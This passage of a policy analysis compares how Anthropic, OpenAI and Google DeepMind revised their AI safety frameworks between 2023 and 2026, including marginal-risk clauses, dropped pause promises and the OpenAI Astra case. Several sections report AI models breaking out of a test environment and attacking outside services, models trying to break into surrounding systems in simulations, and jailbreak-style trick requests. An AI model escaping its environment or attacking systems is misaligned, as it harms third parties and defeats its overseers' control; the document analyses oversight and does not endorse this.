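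The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and made some of its commitments depend on competitors. In May 2026, in version 3.3, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

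The current threshold involves a smaller and poorer group than the state-weapons threshold of 2025, so in that respect a model might reach it sooner. But replacing a world-leading specialist may be harder than substantially helping a state's existing experts. The February rewrite also came between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate what Anthropic changed in May. The reason Anthropic gave for the change would fit a stricter threshold or a looser one equally well. The current wording does set a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI of 2023, so the threshold can't drift upwards as people get used to more capable models.

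### OpenAI's rule for releasing dangerous models

OpenAI made most of its changes at once, in April 2025. Its first framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a beta, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
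|---|---|---|
| Release | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | A High model needs "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" |
| Biology, high level | Helps a person with basic training make a known weapon, or an expert develop a new one | Helps a person with basic training make a known weapon |
| Cybersecurity, critical level | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
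| Versions tested | Includes models "fine-tuned" for the particular misuse | Depends on expected access, with fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties "will" audit the scores | Third parties test a model if OpenAI decides it is warranted, "when available and feasible" |

Under the old release rule, OpenAI could release a model that scored high before safeguards if the safeguards brought its score down to medium. OpenAI found the second score by running the same tests again on the protected model. It now calls this approach flawed, with some justification. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 dangerous biology questions, and only 2 after OpenAI trains it to refuse. If somebody finds a jailbreak a week later, the model may answer 75, and the second score would not have reflected that risk. The tests also could not measure the benefit of monitoring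 users and banning the dangerous ones. Under the new rule, OpenAI's staff have to identify how harm could happen and assess each safeguard against those possibilities.

The old rule did set a ceiling on the remaining risk. In biology, a model scored medium if it helped existing experts, and high if it helped people with only basic training. So a model that still gave real help to a biology undergraduate after safeguards was too dangerous to release. The new rule has no such ceiling, only the word "sufficiently". OpenAI could have adopted the better assessment of safeguards and still required them to reduce the risk to a defined level.

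It said it removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd way to describe medium, which was the highest score a model could have on release. More charitably, it may have meant that the boundary between medium and high was what mattered, and that boundary remains as the High threshold. Even so, the old framework required measuring a model against that boundary both before and after safeguards, while the new one requires it only before.

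OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a reason to hold back a model. Under the beta, a model was rated high if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, so a rating one level higher would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit the company's criteria, which require a severe harm such as thousands of deaths.

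OpenAI wrote its own definition of severe harm, though, and a stolen election might not meet it. In the beta, OpenAI had warned that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. The measures it offers instead apply to people who already have the model, so none of them would stop OpenAI from releasing it.

OpenAI moved two other dangers to the "research categories", which have no thresholds. One was nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI said it could not study fully without classified information. The other was autonomous replication, which Anthropic had downgraded six months before. In the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild was critical, and OpenAI could not continue developing it without enough mitigation to bring the risk down. In the new framework, the suggested response is to make replication a tracked category again. OpenAI considered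 its account of the threat too immature for a firm rule. This may be true, but it had a rule in 2023, when it openly described its thresholds as speculative.

The framework's change log, which has twelve entries, records that OpenAI replaced regular safety drills with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. The 2023 drills were partly meant to test how the company would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The log does not list that OpenAI also narrowed its use of fine-tuned models in tests, dropped its promise of audits, and removed experts from the high biological threshold. Helping an expert develop a new weapon now counts only at the critical level, and only if the weapon is highly dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to catch weaker new weapons as an early sign of catastrophic ones.

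OpenAI openly gave one commercial reason, which was that it wanted automated tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment". It took the number of releases as given and made the tests fit around it.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its policy considerably stricter by lowering part of the threshold for the critical level in cybersecurity. A model could now meet it by being able to attack many critical systems, rather than having to find flaws in all the world's software. This mattered by August 2026, when OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model might be critical. The model would have been much further from meeting that part of the old definition. A company that wanted only to remove obstacles would be unlikely to make this change. The new framework also covers important AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and requires a written report on the safeguards for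 each dangerous model.

### The changes compared

Companies do not always revise their frameworks in the same direction. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its own research into how AI manipulates people. It evidently thought the danger was definite enough for a threshold, which weakens OpenAI's case for removing one. However, the two companies may disagree about how severe a harm has to be to need a threshold.

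| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Nearest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Unclear | Fixed tests miss new risks or are too strict | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| | Tests every six months, not three | Looser | Short intervals led to rushed tests | |
| | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | The ability does not call for ASL-3 | |
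| | No protection against distillation at ASL-2 | Looser | These models are not dangerous enough | |
| | New threshold for AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun risk assessment | |
| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests | Looser | Abilities do not come in levels | Five weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter | To clarify when ASL-3 is not enough | |
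| April 2025, OpenAI | Low and medium removed, release rule rewritten | Unclear | Levels unused; repeating the tests was flawed | A day before o3 |
| | Persuasion dropped | Looser | Does not fit the criteria for severe harm | |
| | Replication and nuclear weapons lose their thresholds | Looser | Threats poorly understood or classified | |
| | Less fine-tuning, fewer promised audits, narrower biology threshold | Looser | Not in the change log | |
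| | Critical cybersecurity threshold easier to reach | Tighter | Not in the change log | |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 | Looser | Theft adds little to the main threats | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | New threshold for manipulation | Tighter | New research on manipulation | Two months before Gemini 3 |
| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | New wording for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | To match the threat better | None mentioned |

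Eight of the fifteen changes loosen requirements, four tighten them and three are unclear. The exact count means little, because the revisions could be divided differently and vary in importance. Most of the tighter changes add or lower thresholds for abilities that models did not yet have, so they required nothing of the companies at the time. But several of the looser ones removed work that the companies would otherwise have had to do soon, such as testing every three months, defining ASL-4 tests and guarding against insiders.

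Three of the four revisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made between October 2024 and May 2025 came in the eight days before a major model release. If a company releases a major model every ten weeks, a revision on a random date has about a one in nine chance of falling in that window. The timing looks suspicious, but it could be innocent if a company wants its new rules in force before it judges a new model by them. The tighter changes in those revisions came just as close to a release as the looser ones.

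A more informative test is whether the old rule would have stopped the next product. Lehman's would have, because the firm could not have bought Archstone within its limit. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, the old release rule was not holding back any model on those grounds, and OpenAI gained no immediate revenue by rewriting it. But it also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science and would soon create such risks. It therefore changed its rule for dangerous models when it expected to have some soon. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts that a promise will start to look not worth keeping at that point, but a conscientious company would also check then whether its rule would work.

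## Making the limit depend on competitors

The revisions compared so far changed what a company required of its own models, regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written rules that let them require weaker safeguards because of a competitor's conduct. These rules rely on the marginal risk argument, which holds that a release is acceptable because it adds little to the risk that competitors' products already create. Anthropic defines it as the claim that its own systems' risks look smaller when compared with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company cannot avoid those risks by itself, but they are not unavoidable for the industry, since each competitor could avoid its own share.

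### How small additions add up

Suppose eight companies are each about to release a model with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, independently of the others. All eight agree that a total risk above 2% would be intolerable.

| Companies that have released | Total risk | Increase due to the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | – |
| 2 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 33% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 25% |
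| 8 | 3.9% | 14% |

The fifth company takes the total risk past 2%. It can correctly argue that holding back would lower the risk only from 2.5% to 2%, and any of the others could argue much the same. If every company goes ahead for this reason, the total reaches 3.9%, almost twice the level they had agreed was intolerable.

Another problem, shown in the last column, is that a limit set relative to the existing risk gets easier to meet as that risk grows. If each company promised to add no more than a fifth to the existing risk, a second company could not release its model when the total was 0.5%, but a sixth company could when the total was already 2.5%.

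The marginal risk argument is stronger when one product can replace another. A terrorist who already has help from one unguarded model gains little from a second, so a company's filters may prevent almost nothing if a competitor has none. But if only two companies lack filters, each can excuse itself by pointing to the other, even though the danger would disappear if both installed them. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, because each company's model is a separate source of that risk, as in the table.

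### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its framework in April 2025. The section lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

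Under these conditions, OpenAI can't lower its safeguards just because it suspects a competitor of carelessness, and it can't lower them quietly. But staying ahead of the worst competitor is a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 60%, OpenAI could go down to 61% and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and it might judge that each of several small reductions doesn't raise the risk meaningfully.

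Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safeguard decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to that step. A competitor's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change.

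### The pause that Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's policy of 2023 contained a more demanding promise. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces, the company committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. (Mowshowitz is the writer known as thezvi.)

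According to GovAI, Anthropic said from the start, in 2023, that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

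The marginal risk argument had been in Anthropic's policy for 16 months before the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic left the broader exception out of its log of the second version's most notable changes, which may be one reason many readers missed it. The old policy also allowed measures short of a pause. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels until it could.

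### Version 3.0

The rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed its promise to keep its models' risks at acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same, and with it the implied promise to pause. For each threshold, it instead listed what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and, in a second list, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

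| A model that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | A similar argument that covers well-resourced attackers |
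| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, tests of the model's alignment, and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A similar argument that covers the most powerful states and malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive |

A fourth threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for that threshold and for the first one in the table. To meet them for the other two, it would probably need security in line with SL4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic no longer promises to reach that level of security unilaterally.

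GovAI identified an important change in Anthropic's default safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches differ most when outsiders don't know how careful a competitor is, which is probably the usual situation. In that case, Anthropic would have kept the strict safeguards under the old policy, but may keep the weaker ones under the new policy.

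The rewrite also removed the threshold for models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, but not to pause. Anthropic dropped this requirement when it was about to matter, two weeks after announcing that it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. GovAI notes that the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground.

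The policy began to require more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument to proceed, it must also compare itself with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

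The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. When marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This requirement makes it harder to use the marginal risk argument carelessly, and Anthropic has kept it in later versions of the policy. But the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, including what counts as a major role. An executive who wanted to avoid the extra vote could also argue that the absolute risk was low, which would make the comparison with competitors unnecessary.

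### The three competitor scenarios

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. Appendix A of the policy describes three scenarios, in which "highly capable" means crossing the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, that threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Scenario | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay? |
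|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
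| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table omits a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell whether they are all careful. Anthropic has not committed to any delay in that case, which may well be the most common one because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second scenario is also hard to satisfy because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all five meet that standard is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

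Both promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not greatly speed up AI research would trigger neither promise.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information to tell whether a scenario applies. Even its own models can be difficult to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data but concluded only that it was "plausible" that the models of July 2026 had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has to make similar judgements about competitors that have no duty to give it any information.

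Appendix A became more than hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on expected future models, which it did not specify. Whether the first scenario now applies depends on how soon those models arrive and on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

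By then Anthropic had extended the appendix's preface, writing in version 3.4, from July, that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the scenarios don't cover. The company could satisfy this by considering a pause and deciding against it. But on 30 November it did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

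### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is stronger for longer pauses. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. If it has to wait years for a level of security that nobody has achieved, it will fall far behind. Anthropic's old promise covered both cases, and its reasoning justifies an exception for the long pause much better than for the short one.

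It also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which every company can believe about itself. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull competitors towards safer practices more effectively when it is ahead. He concedes that it can still do so to some extent from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race as well. If the safety practices they copy are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the benefit of copying them does not make up for the added racing.

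Anthropic also argued that some safeguards are beyond any single company. Its announcement of the new policy cited a RAND report stating that SL5 security, which is designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but the standard Anthropic moved into its industry-wide recommendations was mainly SL4, one level lower. SL4 may be too expensive for a company that also wants to release models quickly, but that doesn't make it impossible.

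The announcement gave another reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger and prompt governments and competitors to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Even a large laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, the American government had put economic growth and competitiveness first. GovAI was more hopeful, and thought a pause would have been a credible warning and might have spurred others to act.

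Another argument for the change, which GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that consequence makes it easier for the company to assess its models honestly, but it also means that the assessment forces the company to do less.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

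Many people had taken the pause to be binding. Mowshowitz quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses passing the Sirens.

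Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. The policy had always allowed for revision, and the exception for competitors had been public since 2024, so read literally, it left Anthropic free to change its commitments. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the lines were fixed, because people relied on it when deciding whether to support the company. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

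Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said abandoning it was right, but that a company should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thought admitting the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the promise on the day of a release.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defended the rewrite as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would have the most influence in a less favourable political climate. He admitted that the company had mispredicted that climate, and pointed out that the new policy offered more transparency that outsiders could verify. Habryka answered that commitments aren't firm if a company keeps experimenting with them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that companies know too little to choose binding commitments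 wisely and may regret the ones they make. This is a reasonable warning against detailed rules, but a company could also use it to justify avoiding all commitments.

Mowshowitz also expected the change to make competitors less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those who wanted to press ahead. This is plausible because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. In theory, the change could instead encourage competitors to hold back. If Anthropic promises to pause whatever others do, a competitor can carry on and take the lead, whereas a promise to pause only when others do gives competitors something in return for holding back. This works only if each company can see that the others are holding back and one careless company doesn't free the rest from their promises. Appendix A meets neither condition, since Anthropic has to rely on its own best estimate and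 its promise to match careful competitors lapses if a single relevant one falls short.

GovAI reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying the policy. It still thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it saw only three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise openly. It preferred the last because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim its marginal risk was small when it wasn't.

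That temptation remains under version 3.0, which still lets Anthropic proceed on a marginal risk argument. Anthropic could have kept its old default of strict safeguards and added the new approval rule, requiring the board and the trust to approve any use of the exception. It would then have had to show that competitors were careless before relaxing the safeguards. GovAI suggested other promises that would have been only a small burden, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

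Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned things relevant to its policy, chiefly that thresholds were hard to measure and that governments had been slow to act. But it reported no evidence that the strict safeguards exceeded what the danger required, and it still recommends similar ones to the whole industry. Removing the pause was therefore mostly erosion, because what had changed was Anthropic's view of the downsides of acting alone. The company was unusually open about the removal and did not lower the safeguards already in place.

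Mowshowitz promised in April 2026 to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The November measures may turn out to qualify. They show that a company can hold back without a binding promise, though Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever its leaders think the cost is too high.

### Banks that kept up with their peers

Banks faced a similar problem before 2008. UBS's board told its investment bank to catch up with competitors, and the investment bank expanded in securities that its limits barely covered. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times that while the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He meant lending for company takeovers, and he expected trouble when easy credit ended. A bank that stopped early would have lost business to those that continued.

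Comparisons between banks make caution look like poor management. Suppose two banks each earn £1 billion a year. One has £5 billion of shareholders' capital, so its return is 20%, and the other has £10 billion, so its return is 10%. The second can survive twice the loss, but in a good year its shareholders see only that it earned half the return. Its managers can raise the return to 20% by doubling the bank's business without adding capital, and defend this by pointing out that the first bank already runs the same risk. Credit Suisse faced similar pressure in 2019, when Archegos asked for lower margin because a rival bank required less.

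Each bank's own risk appetite offers little protection against this, since competitors can profit from its restraint. Governments chose common capital rules instead. In 1988 a committee of banking supervisors from the leading economies agreed on a minimum capital level for international banks, partly to stop banks in lenient countries from gaining an unfair advantage. The minimum did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and supervisors responded by raising it for everyone. A bank can still hold more capital than required, but meeting the minimum doesn't cause it to lose business to a less careful competitor.

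Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. In version 3.0 it wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably to have third parties judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, using similar standards of evidence across countries. GovAI replied that a company that believes this should campaign harder for strong regulation, and thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for. In November 2026 Amodei went further and outlined a law that would include audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

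## What happened when two AI companies reached their thresholds

In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at its highest threshold for the first time, and two months later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Until then, people had little besides the wording of such limits to judge whether they would hold. Both companies had rewritten the relevant rule beforehand, so it is possible to compare what the older and newer versions required in the same situation.

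### OpenAI slows down

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI was still training it in July 2026, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Astra had no part in the attack, but its test results in early August gave OpenAI a separate reason for caution.

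| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity |
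| 3 September | Released Astra |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results.)

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), set out stricter security rules for Astra. The company paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

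OpenAI had concluded by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ran simulations based on the July attack, with the usual safeguards off. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of them, and Astra in none. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

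These are large improvements, but they don't show whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI is supposed to decide under its framework how effective each safeguard has to be, but neither of its September posts gives the figure that the 91.5% had to beat. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also discloses that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the protections OpenAI had just expanded.

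### What the slowdown cost, and what caused it

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much it had spent. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the July attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI would have had to pay for that whether or not Astra was dangerous.

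The largest commercial cost would normally be lost or postponed sales. OpenAI had announced no release date for Astra, so outsiders can't measure the delay directly, but the threshold is very unlikely to have held the model back for longer than the 27 days between the announcement of 7 August and the release. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have spent part of August testing the model anyway. The large training run that it held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so that hold delayed research but not the product that went on sale in September.

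It is harder to work out how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, but its posts don't date the pause, which may have ended before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI, the threshold did prompt the measures of 7 August. It also prompted the extra monitoring, which the company extended from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools once it thought the model might be Critical. Both the attack and the threshold led to the hold on the large run.

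OpenAI made this even less clear by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It may have meant only that it already wanted better safeguards. But its models had just attacked five other organisations, so it was under heavy pressure to look careful and might have held back its next model even without a framework. The framework may also have helped, since a company with a written threshold has already thought about what to do and may respond to an attack faster. Astra would be a much clearer test if the July attack had not happened.

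### Astra under the 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI judged Astra by its April 2025 framework. It is uncertain whether the model would have been rated critical under the company's December 2023 framework. One way to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and success against those two targets falls far short of success across all software.

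Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was also critical if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI kept this criterion word for word in 2025. It explained Astra's rating using the other criterion, about exploiting flaws in many systems, and did not specify whether Astra also met this one. If Astra did, it was critical under both frameworks; otherwise it would have been high in 2023, which covered models able to develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help.

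| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's level before safeguards | High, or critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Critical |
| Further development | At high, allowed with tighter security; at critical, only if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security for the Critical level, then keep the risk sufficiently low |
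| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

For this model, the 2025 framework was therefore stricter about development and looser about release.

The old release rule would have been harder to meet. To release Astra, OpenAI would have had to score the protected model no higher than medium. A model at that level could make skilled attackers more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks, but could do no more than that. Refusing 91.5% of trick requests might not have been enough. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would get at least one past the model with a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The real chance of getting useful help is lower because OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including classifiers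 and the power to ban accounts. If OpenAI had been required to publish a score for the whole protected system, it would have had to show how much these defences lowered that chance.

OpenAI might still have met the 2023 rule. Its text mentions restricting a model to trusted users as one way to lower the risk, and OpenAI did restrict Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. If Astra had been critical under that text, OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start cyberattacks unless told to. The simulations based on the July attack were meant to provide roughly that. The old rule would have set a limit that outsiders could hold the company to, though it would not necessarily have prevented the September release.

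### Whether OpenAI had to halt

The duty to "halt further development" lasts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI describes safeguards and security controls only for the High level. It also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

OpenAI did not halt completely after the announcement of 7 August. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new rules, and on 18 August it reported that a significant number of jobs were still on hold while some Astra training and tests continued. It could defend this by arguing that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, only that it could not rule this out, and that the formal designation came four days after it had restarted the large run. Or it could argue that its new security rules were the Critical standard, so the duty to halt ended almost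 as soon as it began.

The argument about timing is weak. In February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and it would be odd to be less cautious about Critical, the higher level. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, although the separate instruction to halt refers to the threshold itself.

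The other argument is better, because under the framework the halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. But none of OpenAI's four posts from August and September mentions the duty to halt or labels any document a Critical standard. The closest passage, in the 1 September post, requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" misuse and can quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. Those are aims rather than a detailed standard, and OpenAI published them after restarting the large run. It may have had a detailed internal standard weeks earlier, but outsiders can't confirm that, so they can't tell whether it kept the promise.

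OpenAI's promised update to the framework was late. On 18 August, the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it designated Astra.

The slowdown was still real. OpenAI held back its largest run, disclosed an unwelcome finding before it was certain of it, and restricted a product's most dangerous abilities. It also had a clause that allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had been careless, but it had to admit using the clause, and its posts contain no such admission. However, the halt accounted for little of this restraint. OpenAI decided for itself which jobs to pause, which to continue and when its security was good enough.

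### Three versions of Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also mentions recent cyber incidents at every major AI company, so the claim deserves some scepticism. By then Anthropic was approaching a threshold of its own, for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

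The danger is that AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate, so that other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic has found it hard to define a test for this and has written three since February.

| Version | When Anthropic counts the threshold as met |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), 24 February | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
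| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), 2 April | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI |
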